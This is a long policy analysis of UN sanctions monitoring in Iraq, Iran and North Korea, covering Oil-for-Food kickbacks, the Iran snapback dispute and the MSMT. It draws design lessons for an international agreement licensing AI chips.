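Resolution 1051 set up a system for gathering information that the Council intended to keep after lifting the embargo. Iraq and the exporter's government each reported planned sales, so inspectors could compare the two reports and then visit the place where Iraq said it would use the item. If only one side reported a sale, the inspectors knew to ask about it. The visits stopped when the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. A register of AI chips could work the same way, with the seller and the buyer each reporting every sale.

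The 2002 Goods Review List reversed the approach of resolution 1284, which had sent every unlisted product to the Committee, even harmless ones. Unlisted products could now be approved without going to the Committee, including dangerous ones that nobody had thought to list. The drafters tried to limit that risk by making the list thorough. It ran to 332 pages, according to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime*, and included specific types of advanced telecommunications equipment, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme for Six Months* (2001). Experts also looked for military goods that the Council had banned outright, as the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Reconsideration Procedures* explains.

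The Council adopted the list unanimously, although Syria expressed strong reservations (the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002)). Seven months later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1454 (2002)* (2002) ordered regular reviews of the list and told the Committee to recommend additions and deletions.

### Five billion dollars on hold

In January 1999, 115 contracts for oil industry parts, worth about $45 million, were on hold, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme (1999). By May 2001, holds on all goods totaled $3.7 billion. UN News' *Iraq* attributed a sharp rise that month largely to one $147 million electricity contract. Holds peaked at about $5 billion in 2002.

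Officials interviewed for the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Management of the Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) said that the United States placed about 90 per cent of the holds and the United Kingdom about 10 per cent. Only these two governments regularly studied the full contracts. The US mission sent every application to Washington, where the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies examined it. The most common reasons for a hold were possible military use and missing technical details.

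France, Russia and China complained that the holds harmed ordinary Iraqis. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian operation in Baghdad, Denis Halliday and Hans von Sponeck, resigned in protest at the sanctions. The Secretary-General had found by 1998 that decaying infrastructure was undermining the aid. Vaccines, for example, need electricity to stay cold, so a hold on a generator could waste doses that the Committee had already approved.

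The United States replied that Iraq's government was largely to blame, and told the Council in March 2000 that Iraq left supplies in warehouses and ordered too little medicine. The extent of the harm from sanctions was also disputed. A 1999 UNICEF survey reported that child mortality had more than doubled in central and southern Iraq, but later surveys found no such rise. In 2017 Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli of the London School of Economics concluded that Iraq's government had manipulated the 1999 data. A study for the Volcker inquiry found that Oil-for-Food had maintained minimal standards of nutrition and health.

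Many of the holds seem to have been unnecessary. When the Goods Review List came into force, the UN office reassessed many of the contracts on hold and released a large number because their goods were not on the list. One of the released contracts was for fogging machines, which can spray insecticide but might also spray a chemical weapon. The United States and the United Kingdom had both placed holds on it, but they had also voted for the list, under which the machines did not need the Committee's approval.

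### What Iraq took from the programme

Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of goods from 3,614 companies, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005). Iraq received illegal surcharges on contracts with 139 of the oil companies and kickbacks on contracts with 2,253 of the goods suppliers. The inquiry warned that an agent might have made the payments without a company's knowledge.

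| Source of illicit income, 1997 to 2003 | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Oil surcharges | $0.2 billion | Buyers paid 10 to 50 cents a barrel outside the escrow account |
| Kickbacks on goods | $1.6 billion | Suppliers paid "after-sales-service" and transport fees |
| Smuggling | $8.4 billion | Iraq sold oil to its neighbours outside the programme |

Kickbacks turned UN-controlled money into cash that Iraq could spend freely. If a supplier wanted $1 million for a shipment and the ministry demanded 10 per cent, they would write a contract for $1.1 million. The escrow account would pay that amount, and the supplier would send $100,000 to a bank account that Iraq controlled. The supplier's profit would be the same, but the fund for Iraqi civilians would lose $100,000. Iraq could demand kickbacks because the programme let it choose its suppliers, so a company that refused to pay could lose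 the contract.

The United States and the United Kingdom found a way to reduce the surcharges Iraq collected on its oil. The Committee had to approve Iraq's oil prices in advance, and Iraq had been setting them low enough for buyers to pay a surcharge and still make a profit. From October 2001 the two governments withheld their approval until after tankers had loaded the oil, when everyone knew the market price. This left buyers less profit from which to pay the surcharges, and Iraq dropped them in September 2002. Russia and China had objected, but the Committee could not approve prices without American and British agreement. Iraq also sold less oil as a result, which left less money for food and medicine.

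Smuggling brought in more than four-fifths of the illicit income, although only $3.2 billion of it was cash and much of the rest came as goods or debt relief. The CIA's 2004 estimate of $10.9 billion from smuggling, which the Council on Foreign Relations cites, appears to cover the whole sanctions period and is close to the inquiry's own total of $11 billion since 1991.

The Committee knew about much of this trade. It merely "took note" of Jordan's plan to import Iraqi oil. For several years it put off Turkey's request for permission to trade, then dropped it from the agenda. The United States tolerated both countries' trade but objected to Syria's, while Russia and France were reluctant to act against Syria. After Syria joined the Council in 2002, it could block any inquiry itself. UN-funded inspectors were posted at several of the main border crossings but had no authority to examine goods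 outside the programme.

The corruption extended to the UN. The inquiry found that Benon Sevan, who ran the Office of the Iraq Programme, had secretly sought and profited from allocations of Iraqi oil. Sevan denied this. According to a United Nations press release, Volcker told governments that both the individual cases of corruption and the "politicization of the process" stood out.

### Why high prices passed

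In 1996 the United States proposed that examiners compare contract prices with world prices and look for fraud. The final rules gave the Secretariat the narrower task of examining "the details of price and value". Its customs experts were not specialists in international commodity markets, and their number did not keep up with the work. The number of contracts rose from hundreds to 4,000, and the number of separate items in them rose from about 8,500 to nearly 185,000.

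The experts still reported concerns about the prices in at least 70 contracts in 2001 and 2002, including one for computers at about twice the market price. The Independent Inquiry Committee found only one that members had put on hold because of its price. The United Kingdom also wrote to the UN office in April 2001 about 15 contracts with unusual payment terms. Fourteen were approved, and suppliers fulfilled 11. Iraqi records show that the government had demanded kickbacks on at least 10 of those 11.

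The British and American governments were already under attack for their holds on dual-use goods, and they chose to defend those rather than holds over price. The United Kingdom told the inquiry that it was "politically impossible to sustain holds on the basis of price alone" without the UN office's support. Some members assumed that the office was dealing with prices, but the office believed it had no authority to reject a contract over its price. It asked suppliers to explain their prices and passed on the answers, such as "better negotiation with the client", without assessing them.

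In March 2001, the United States proposed sending warnings to suppliers, but the Committee could not agree to do so. Russia said there was no proof of kickbacks, and members could not agree to open an investigation that might have found it. The Committee's rules did not require it to investigate most violations.

Putting weapons first was reasonable, but the inquiry pointed out that Iraq could spend the kickbacks on smuggled weapons more dangerous than the goods on hold. Blocking all 70 contracts would not have solved the problem, because the kickbacks that Iraq is known to have demanded on them came to $9.2 million, less than 1 per cent of the total.

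Reviewers were unlikely to catch a 10 per cent surcharge by examining contracts one at a time, because the fair price of many goods is uncertain by more than that. The surcharge was easier to see by comparing prices across the whole programme. In late 2000 a UN official told Japan that prices had recently risen by 12 to 20 per cent. A body that licensed AI chips should therefore compare prices across all sales as well as checking each sale.

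### Did contract review keep Iraq from rearming?

After the 2003 invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for banned weapons. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not rebuilt its chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programmes, although it had developed missiles that exceeded the permitted range. UN weapons inspectors were absent from December 1998 to November 2002, so inspections alone cannot explain why Iraq did not rebuild these programmes.

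The Independent Inquiry Committee credited Oil-for-Food with helping to keep banned weapons out of Iraq's hands, mainly by allowing the sanctions to stay in place longer. But war and earlier inspections also contributed by destroying much of Iraq's equipment. Saddam Hussein also had a reason to avoid being caught rearming, because he wanted the Council to lift the sanctions. The Survey Group concluded that he intended to resume some weapons work once the sanctions ended.

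How much contract review contributed to the result is unknown. It probably stopped some useful equipment, but Iraq could spend about $5 billion in cash from smuggling, surcharges and kickbacks without review, and it used some of its illicit income to buy conventional arms and missile engines. The escrow account was probably more important, because it kept most of the $64 billion in official oil revenue out of the government's direct control. An AI agreement would have no equivalent, since governments and companies would buy chips with their own money.

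### Licensing AI chips

The closest current parallel is the US export licensing system. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved sales of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, which had sought 3.4 million, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). At $50,000 each, the approved chips would cost about $44 billion, more than Iraq spent on goods during the entire Oil-for-Food programme.

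A licensed sale may never take place. US records list AI chips approved for China as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026), and by November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite having approval (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). An AI agreement should make licences expire and require sellers to report each delivery. Otherwise a buyer could use an old licence to explain smuggled chips.

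**List design.** A list of AI chips defined by performance could be far shorter than the 332-page list used for Iraq. But companies can design chips to fall just below a limit, as Nvidia did when it made the A800 and H800 for China in 2022 and 2023. The parties would therefore need to revise the list often, and could let a technical body add a new chip provisionally until they voted on it.

The buyer and the location also matter. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD had approval to buy chips and are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The Pentagon added some approved buyers to the list only after they had their licences, so a licensing body would need the power to suspend undelivered orders. A November 2026 US rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in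 countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Before the Goods Review List, any sanctions committee member could delay an Iraqi contract indefinitely. Delay would be expensive for chip buyers too. If a $50,000 chip became obsolete in five years, a six-month hold would waste a tenth of its useful life, worth $5,000. For 10,000 chips, the loss would be $50 million.

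Reviewers would have fewer contracts to read than the UN's customs experts did. If each application covered at least 1,000 chips, the 879,868 chips would have needed no more than 880 applications. Small orders could go through automatically if someone added up each buyer's purchases. Otherwise, a smuggler could split a large order among front companies.

Iraq paid for its own supervision through the oil-for-food programme, which set aside 2.2 per cent of oil revenue for administration and 0.8 per cent for weapons inspections. A fee of 0.8 per cent on $44 billion of chips would raise about $350 million, far more than any sanctions panel costs. But if a licensing body kept fees from the sales it approved, it would have a reason to approve more of them. The US government has a similar conflict of interest, because President Trump said it would take 25 per cent of the revenue from H200 sales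 to China. An AI agreement could avoid this conflict by charging the same fee for every application, approved or not, or by funding the body from its members' contributions.

**Corruption.** Limits on a valuable good make permission to buy it valuable too. Suppose a chip cost $50,000 with a licence but $70,000 on the black market. A buyer willing to resell the chips could then make up to $200 million from a licence for 10,000, and could spend some of that on bribes. The right to buy Iraqi oil below the market price was valuable for the same reason. Iraq gave this right to politicians and officials, who could pass it on to a trader for a commission.

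Publishing each licence, with the buyer, quantity and price, would make favouritism easier to spot. Companies would object to publishing prices, but they could give them to the licensing body in confidence. Auditors should also report to someone other than the head of the licensing office. Oil-for-Food lacked effective auditing, and Sevan obstructed the oversight that existed.

The licensing body's inspectors would also need authority to examine unlicensed shipments. Without it, they could end up like the UN's inspectors in Iraq, who checked the paperwork on legal goods but had no authority to examine the smugglers' trucks that drove past.

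## Iran: from expert panel to procurement channel to disputed snapback

A panel of experts investigated Iran's trade from 2010 until 2015, when the Council replaced it with a system to license Iran's nuclear-related imports. This system was narrower than Oil-for-Food, which ended in 2003.

### Eight experts, 2010 to 2015

The panel had up to eight members and initially had broad support. In June 2011 the Council renewed it by 14 votes to none (United Nations, *Security Council Authorizes Expert Panel Helping to Monitor Sanctions on Iran*, 2011). Lebanon abstained because it had also abstained on resolution 1929, which created the panel. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, called the panel "an important component of the Iranian sanctions regime" (United Nations meeting record, 2011). The 2012 renewal was unanimous.

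Some of the panel's clearest cases concerned Iranian arms exports, which the Council had banned. In October 2010 Nigeria found rockets and other ammunition in 13 containers from Iran. In March 2011 Turkey inspected an Iranian cargo plane bound for Syria and found rifles, machine guns and mortar shells declared as car parts. In 2012 the sanctions committee listed a trading company and two men over the Nigerian shipment. Later that year it listed Yas Air, the airline that operated the plane, and another company. Russia and China could have blocked these listings but did not.

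The panel also followed purchases for the nuclear programme. In 2014 it described titanium tubes hidden inside steel pipes, and petrochemical companies used as cover for buying parts for a reactor at Arak. In its last report, in 2015, it said the United Kingdom had told it about an active procurement network linked to two sanctioned centrifuge companies. Governments had otherwise reported almost no new cases. The panel suggested that Iran might be buying less, or that governments might be keeping quiet to protect the nuclear talks. An AI panel would face the same uncertainty if reports of smuggling fell while the United States and China were negotiating.

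The panel needed the committee's consent to publish its 2011 report, and members did not give it. Journalists obtained a copy that May, so the findings became public but stayed out of the official record. The report described Iran's use of front companies and disguised shipments as deliberate and continuing. The committee released later reports, and its chair told the Council that the last one could be a useful guide for states applying the sanctions (United Nations, 2015).

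### The procurement channel

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted IAEA monitoring and limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and, in January 2016, ended the earlier UN sanctions, along with the committee and the panel.

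One Council member acted as facilitator, and a small team in the Secretariat prepared a report from the Secretary-General every six months. The Council did not create a new panel. Iran could buy nuclear-related goods, including dual-use goods for ordinary industry, through a procurement channel. A proposed sale went through five steps.

1. The exporter's government sent a proposal to the Council, which passed it to a working group of the deal's participants.
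2. The group had 20 working days to consider it, or 30 if a participant asked for more time. The proposal passed if nobody disapproved.
3. If somebody did disapprove, any two participants could refer the proposal to the Joint Commission, the deal's governing body. They had five working days to do so, and the commission had ten to decide by consensus.
4. The commission sent its recommendation to the Council, which had five working days to reject it. Otherwise the recommendation took effect.
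5. The exporter's government reported the delivery within ten days. The IAEA could check how Iran used specialised nuclear goods, and the exporter's government could check dual-use goods.

The longest route took 50 working days, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom had been able to hold Iraqi contracts indefinitely. In the fourth step, a recommendation to approve a sale stood unless the Council rejected it, which required at least nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. A permanent member that opposed the sale therefore had to stop it earlier, in the commission.

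The procurement channel received only a few dozen proposals and approved most of them, whereas Oil-for-Food had handled thousands of contracts. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which deterred many companies from trading with Iran regardless of the channel's decisions. The channel's record is therefore weak evidence of how such a system would cope with the AI chip trade, where a licensing body might receive hundreds of applications in six months. But an AI agreement could copy the channel's deadlines and its checks on how goods were used after delivery.

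### The dispute over drones in Ukraine

Until October 2023, resolution 2231 also restricted transfers of missile technology to and from Iran. In October 2022, Ukraine and several Western governments said Russia was using Iranian drones covered by this restriction, and Ukraine invited UN experts to examine captured drones.

Russia denied the accusation and said that the Secretariat had no mandate to investigate. It argued that inspecting drones at Western governments' request would breach Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments, and it threatened to reconsider its cooperation with the Secretariat. Western governments replied that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had to report on whether states were following the resolution and could not do so without looking at evidence. They had a precedent, because Secretariat staff had already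 examined debris from missiles and drones fired at Saudi Arabia. At the end of 2022, Guterres had still not sent anyone to Ukraine.

Given that precedent, the Western governments had the better argument, but resolution 2231 made the dispute possible by asking for reports without specifying how the Secretariat could investigate. By contrast, the Council had expressly told the old panel to gather and examine information. An AI agreement that relied on a small secretariat should state whether its staff may inspect chips or data centres when a government invites them.

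### A vote that a veto could not win

Under the Council's usual voting rule, Russia or China could have vetoed the return of sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Snapback removed that power by having the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief instead of whether to restore sanctions. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the Council did not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of the thirtieth day.

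Russia and China could vote to continue the sanctions relief, but they could not use their vetoes to preserve it. A resolution to continue the relief needed nine votes, and the United States, the United Kingdom or France could veto it alone. Any one of the three could therefore restore the sanctions, provided it was still a participant.

The first attempt to use snapback failed because of that condition. The United States notified the Council in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, arguing that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. The remaining participants and the Council's president replied that it had lost its right to do so when it left, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). On 19 September 2020 the US government declared that the sanctions had returned. Guterres wrote that the legal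 uncertainty prevented him from acting, so the UN did not restore the committee or the panel. The Biden administration withdrew the US claim in February 2021.

Snapback was "automatic" only in that it needed no vote in favour of sanctions, and UN officials still had to decide whether anyone had validly started it.

### August and September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the E3, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. Snapback was due to expire with the rest of resolution 2231 on 18 October. The E3 had offered to extend that deadline if Iran accounted for its enriched uranium, cooperated with the IAEA and resumed talks with the United States.

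On 9 September Iran signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA. Russia presented the agreement as serious progress, but France said Iran had still not revealed the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium.

The Council voted on 19 September on whether to continue the sanctions relief. Four members voted in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

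China and Russia then proposed extending resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026 to allow more time for talks. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records the same vote totals for this proposal on 26 September. Several members that voted no said they wanted diplomacy to continue but objected that the text demanded no specific steps from Iran. Slovenia wanted precise conditions, and Sierra Leone wanted deadlines for restoring inspectors' access and lowering enrichment.

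The sanctions returned at midnight GMT, which was 8 p.m. on 27 September in New York, so officials give the date as either 27 or 28 September.

### The legal arguments

Russia and China deny that snapback took place. Russia set out their case in detail at a Council meeting on 12 March 2026, recorded in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). It argued that under the "clean hands" principle, a government that breaks an agreement cannot use that agreement's remedies. In its view, the E3 had broken the deal by failing to give Iran the promised economic benefits and by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in October 2023.

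Russia also argued that the E3 had skipped a required step. The deal provides for a dispute procedure before a complaint goes to the Council, with 35 days to resolve a disagreement, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster. The E3 say they used this procedure in 2020, but Russia says serious procedural defects meant that it never began. By Russia's account, the notification was therefore void, the vote of 19 September had no effect, and all the UN measures ended permanently on 18 October 2025.

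The E3 and the United States rely on the wording of resolution 2231. The United Kingdom told the Council that snapback required only a notification from a participant that believed there was significant non-performance. France added that the E3 had followed paragraphs 11 and 12, which set out the mechanism, and that the UN Secretariat and the IAEA had recognised the result.

The text of the resolution favors the Western case because it makes a participant's belief the test and does not require the Council to verify that belief. But the objection based on the dispute procedure has some basis. Under the JCPOA, a government complaining to the Council should describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure, and it is debatable whether talks that began in 2020 could justify a notification in 2025.

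The clean hands argument would make snapback almost unusable, because most participants have accused others of breaking the deal. The United States, for example, told the March meeting that Russia had violated resolution 2231 by buying Iranian drones. The E3 had joined in a related argument in 2020, when they said the United States had lost its rights by leaving the deal. Their own position was different because they had never left.

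No court has decided between the two sides, so each acts on its own reading. The UN reissued its Iran sanctions list on 28 September 2025, and the European Union quickly passed the rules its members needed to apply it, as Iran Watch (2025) reported. Iran, China and Russia wrote to the Council on 18 October to say its work on the nuclear issue was over. In December Iran's ambassador said the Secretary-General no longer had a mandate even to report on the issue, according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025).

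### A committee that could approve exemptions and little else

The dispute spread to the Council's routine work. The Iran committee had no chair, so the United States took on the chair's duties while it held the Council's presidency in March 2026. It circulated a draft of the report that the committee must submit to the Council every 90 days, but Russia and China blocked it. They also blocked the Council's programme of work for the month because it included a briefing on the committee. The United States held the briefing anyway, according to the March edition of Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). By then the committee had received nine requests for exemptions from the asset freeze.

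In April Russia and China apparently opposed an American update to the sanctions list and rejected the Secretariat's candidates for the panel, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Russia and China also blocked another committee report, which Colombia drafted during its presidency in June. The June edition of Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) says the draft recorded 13 exemption requests, all of which had gone through, and eight proposed experts, none of whom the committee had approved.

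The voting rules explain why some proposals succeeded and others failed.

| Decision | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continue sanctions relief, 19 September 2025 | Nine votes and no veto; failure restores the sanctions | 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstentions: sanctions return |
| Grant 13 exemptions | Passes unless a committee member objects | Nobody formally objects: granted |
| Approve the report, list update and eight experts | Passes unless a committee member objects | Russia and China object: blocked |
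| Hold the briefings of March and June 2026 | Nine votes; no veto on procedure | 11 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions both times: held |
| Renew the panel, 17 September 2026 | Nine votes and no veto | 11 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions: vetoed |

The exemptions went through because Russia and China did not object to the requests, although each time they wrote that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions. They did object to the report. The United States argued that this objection proved the committee existed, since nobody can block a decision in a body that does not exist. The argument is effective in debate but legally weak, because a government may object simply to stop others from treating its silence as consent.

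The briefings were less useful than the vote in favour suggests, because without an agreed report, members mostly repeated their positions. At the June meeting, Liberia proposed that the Secretariat temporarily report on the sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. This would have resembled the arrangement under resolution 2231, but Russia already calls the Secretariat's treatment of the sanctions unlawful.

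### The September 2026 veto

France, which held the Council's presidency in September, scheduled a vote on renewing the revived panel before the panel's term ended on the 26th, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* (2026). On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council for breaking its nuclear safeguards obligations, but Russia and China did not change their position.

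Russia and China vetoed the renewal on 17 September, while Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Russia repeated that the Council had no legal basis for meeting. The United States accused Russia and China of trying "to stifle reporting that implicates their own activities", Anadolu Agency reported. Both explanations may be true, since Russia has held the same legal position since 2025 and a panel would probably have examined its military trade with Iran.

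Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the veto ended a panel that had never started work. The veto still made the panel harder to revive, because the Council would now have to adopt a new resolution, whereas previously the committee only had to approve some names.

After the vote, the United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel through the committee and concentrate instead on getting a chair and updating the sanctions list. Both still require Russian and Chinese consent. At a General Assembly debate on the veto, the United Kingdom insisted that the sanctions still bound every state, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that by 1 October the United States was also promoting a new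 multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. There is no public evidence that such a body, a committee chair or a new UN panel was in place by early December.

### A snapback clause in an AI agreement

Snapback did what its designers mainly wanted, which was to bring back the sanctions even when permanent members objected, as two did. Governments that accept the result are now legally required to freeze assets and stop arms sales, and their banks and exporters have to comply.

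Snapback could not supply people to monitor compliance with the restored sanctions. The sanctions needed no further approval once the 30 days had passed, but the panel needed the committee to accept its members and the Council to renew it within a year, so Russia and China could block it by continuing to refuse. Snapback also could not make either government apply the sanctions. The United States says that Russia supplied attack helicopters to Iran in early 2026, which the restored sanctions prohibited.

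An AI agreement with a snapback clause would need restrictions that the clause could restore. Members could suspend their limits on chip exports to one another when they joined, and notice of a breach would restore those limits unless members voted to keep them suspended. Restored limits would hurt a country that depended on foreign chips, but would have much less effect on the United States, or on China if it could make enough of its own.

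The Iranian timetable would be too slow for an AI agreement. In 30 days, 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and a 35-day dispute procedure beforehand would leave time for a second run. The agreement could instead pause chip deliveries from the day of the notification and hold the dispute procedure during the pause.

The drafters could also settle the questions that divided the Council over Iran. They should specify whether a state that leaves the agreement keeps the right to start snapback, and whether the dispute procedure has to come first. They should also name an official or court to rule within days on whether a notification is valid. A government that lost the ruling might still ignore it, but other governments, banks and chip companies would know which rules applied.

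A clause that one country can use alone is also open to abuse. The United States or China could accuse the other on thin evidence to cut off its access to chips. Requiring notifications from two or three members would make that harder, although close allies could still act together, as the E3 did. Requiring a finding from the technical monitors would be a better safeguard, as long as the accused government could not first leave the monitors without staff.

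For that reason, the monitors should be at work before any breach. The Council disbanded the Iran panel in 2016 and had to recruit a new one after relations among Council members collapsed. An AI agreement could keep its experts in their posts while restrictions were suspended, pay them from a fund collected in advance, and fill vacancies from a list that members had approved when they joined. A hostile government could still refuse the experts visas or ignore their letters, but it could not block their appointment by withholding consent.

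## Monitoring by a coalition outside the UN: the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

If a permanent member of the Council ends a UN panel with a veto, other governments can still investigate by themselves. After Russia ended the North Korea panel in 2024, eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue its work.

### How the North Korea panel ended

On 28 March 2024 the Council voted on extending the panel's mandate for another year. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution, so the mandate ran out on 30 April.

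Russia complained that the panel was biased and relied on Western information. It also objected that the sanctions had no end date, and had asked the Council to require yearly renewal, which would have let Russia veto the sanctions as well as the panel. Russia and China wanted lighter sanctions to restart diplomacy and ease hardship in North Korea, according to Reuters' *US and Asia allies push for new panel to monitor North Korea* (2024).

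In *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), the governments behind the MSMT argue that Russia had another motive for the veto, which was to escape scrutiny. It had been importing North Korean weapons since the autumn of 2023, and the panel had begun to investigate. These governments are not neutral, since they oppose Russia's war in Ukraine, but the timing supports their claim. The panel's report of 7 March 2024 had 30 paragraphs on the arms trade, and Russia cast its veto three weeks later.

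### Eleven governments and a joint statement

The United States, South Korea and Japan were promoting a replacement on 17 April, before the panel closed. On 16 October they announced the MSMT together with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The group first met in Washington in February 2025, according to the Lowy Institute's *Monitoring without mandate* (2025).

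The MSMT monitors the same sanctions as the old UN panel did, and those sanctions still bind every UN member. But the Security Council has never asked anyone to cooperate with the MSMT, and the team's investigators do not have the immunity of UN experts.

The MSMT has disclosed little about how it works. The introduction to its first report names no director or investigators and does not explain how the eleven governments approve a report. All eleven put their names to the statement that accompanied the second report, which suggests that each must at least accept a report before publication. Outsiders cannot tell whether one government can have a finding removed.

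| | North Korea panel | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Council resolution, renewed yearly | Joint statement by eleven governments |
| Who can end it | Any permanent member of the Council | Its own members |
| Who takes part | Eight experts, including a Russian and a Chinese | Eleven governments, all US allies or close partners |
| Other states' cooperation | The Council "urged" it | Voluntary |
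| Reports published | 20 between 2010 and 2024 | Two by August 2026 |

### The report on arms transfers

The MSMT published its first report on 29 May 2025. It is about 30 pages long, compared with 600 for the panel's last report (Kenyon, 2026, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*).

The report accuses Russia and North Korea of breaking the arms embargo. In 2024 alone, North Korea allegedly sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles, more than 200 military vehicles and up to 9 million rounds of ammunition. Russia allegedly supplied air defence equipment in return and helped improve the guidance of North Korea's missiles.

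Most of this relies on claims by governments that the report does not name. Of the 23 paragraphs on arms transfers and troops, 12 begin with a claim attributed to one or more "participating states". An unnamed state also supplied seven of the nine images and maps in that part of the report.

The ammunition figures show why this is a problem. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimated from public information that Russian ships delivered between 4.2 and 5.8 million rounds from August 2023 to March 2025, or at most 290,000 a month. The unnamed state's figure of 9 million covers less than a year and comes to about 780,000 a month. It includes more types of ammunition, which may explain part of the gap. The MSMT published both estimates without reconciling them, and readers cannot examine how the state made its count.

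Other claims have better support. An unnamed state reported that North Korea had sent more than 11,000 troops to Russia. North Korea and Russia acknowledged the deployment in April 2025, but not the number. Conflict Armament Research, the British organisation that examined the Kharkiv missile, documented four more North Korean missiles in Ukraine in August 2024. One contained parts marked "113", possibly the year 2024 in North Korea's calendar. If so, the missile went from the factory to the battlefield in less than eight months.

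That missile research and the Open Source Centre's estimate were already public. The member states' images and delivery totals are harder to find elsewhere, so readers will have the most trouble checking the report's most original evidence.

### The report on hackers and IT workers

The second report, dated 22 October 2025, covers cryptocurrency theft, espionage and North Koreans who get remote computing jobs under false identities. It is 138 pages, much longer than the first, and draws on information from companies as well as governments.

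An outside review, 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report*, called the report one of the most detailed accounts of North Korea's cyber operations. Much of the material had already appeared in scattered company reports, government warnings and panel reports, and the MSMT organised it into a usable form. The reviewer also found new information. The MSMT estimated that IT workers typically earn $3,500 to $10,000 a month, and it documented cases in which they probably took part in thefts themselves. In one case, suspected IT workers stole $62.5 million from an online game called Munchables in 2024 but struggled to move the money.

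The reviewer mainly criticized the report for describing many ways of laundering money without showing how they connect. A government reading it would not know which broker or bank to act against first. Countries with few investigators, including some where North Korea's IT workers operate, would have the most trouble working this out.

The old panel made such connections in the Glocom case, but the MSMT has not yet shown that it can do the same for the people who launder the workers' earnings.

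### Faster, franker and better informed?

The MSMT has so far not worked faster than the UN panel, though a coalition without Russia or China ought to. The panel normally reported twice a year. The MSMT's first report came out 13 months after the panel closed and its second less than five months later, but Security Council Report counted only those two in August 2026. Individual governments can be quicker. In January 2026 the US State Department added three more months of thefts to the figures in the MSMT's October report, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

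The MSMT is frank about Russia because no Russian expert can remove material from its reports. It may be less frank about its own members. Its summary of Conflict Armament Research's work mentions that North Korea bought foreign parts through distributors, but omits that most of the components in the Kharkiv missile came from American companies. The omission is defensible because nobody had accused those companies of a violation, but a Chinese or Russian expert would probably have insisted on including the American share.

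The arms section also includes no reply from Russia or North Korea to the accusations. Penton-Voak, the old panel's former coordinator, thought any successor should keep the panel's right of reply.

The MSMT's clearest improvement over the panel is its access to intelligence. Governments had grown reluctant to share their best material with the panel, and the MSMT's images of ports and an ammunition depot suggest that at least one is now more willing. But the panel looked for its own corroboration before publishing such material. The MSMT promises "rigorous inquiry" but does not explain who checks material supplied by its own members.

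### Penton-Voak's independent body

Penton-Voak argued for monitoring from outside the UN in his 38 North essay, a few months before the MSMT existed. He wrote that governments with no interest in enforcing sanctions should not have a decisive say in monitoring them. He proposed a team of investigators with contracts requiring them to be independent, and with their own satellite images and databases. They would publish regular reports and report incidents as they happened. He suggested placing them inside an existing international organisation that could provide administrative and legal support.

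He accepted that such a body would lose the UN's authority and that nobody would have to help it. He expected accurate reports to earn it a reputation for independence fairly quickly.

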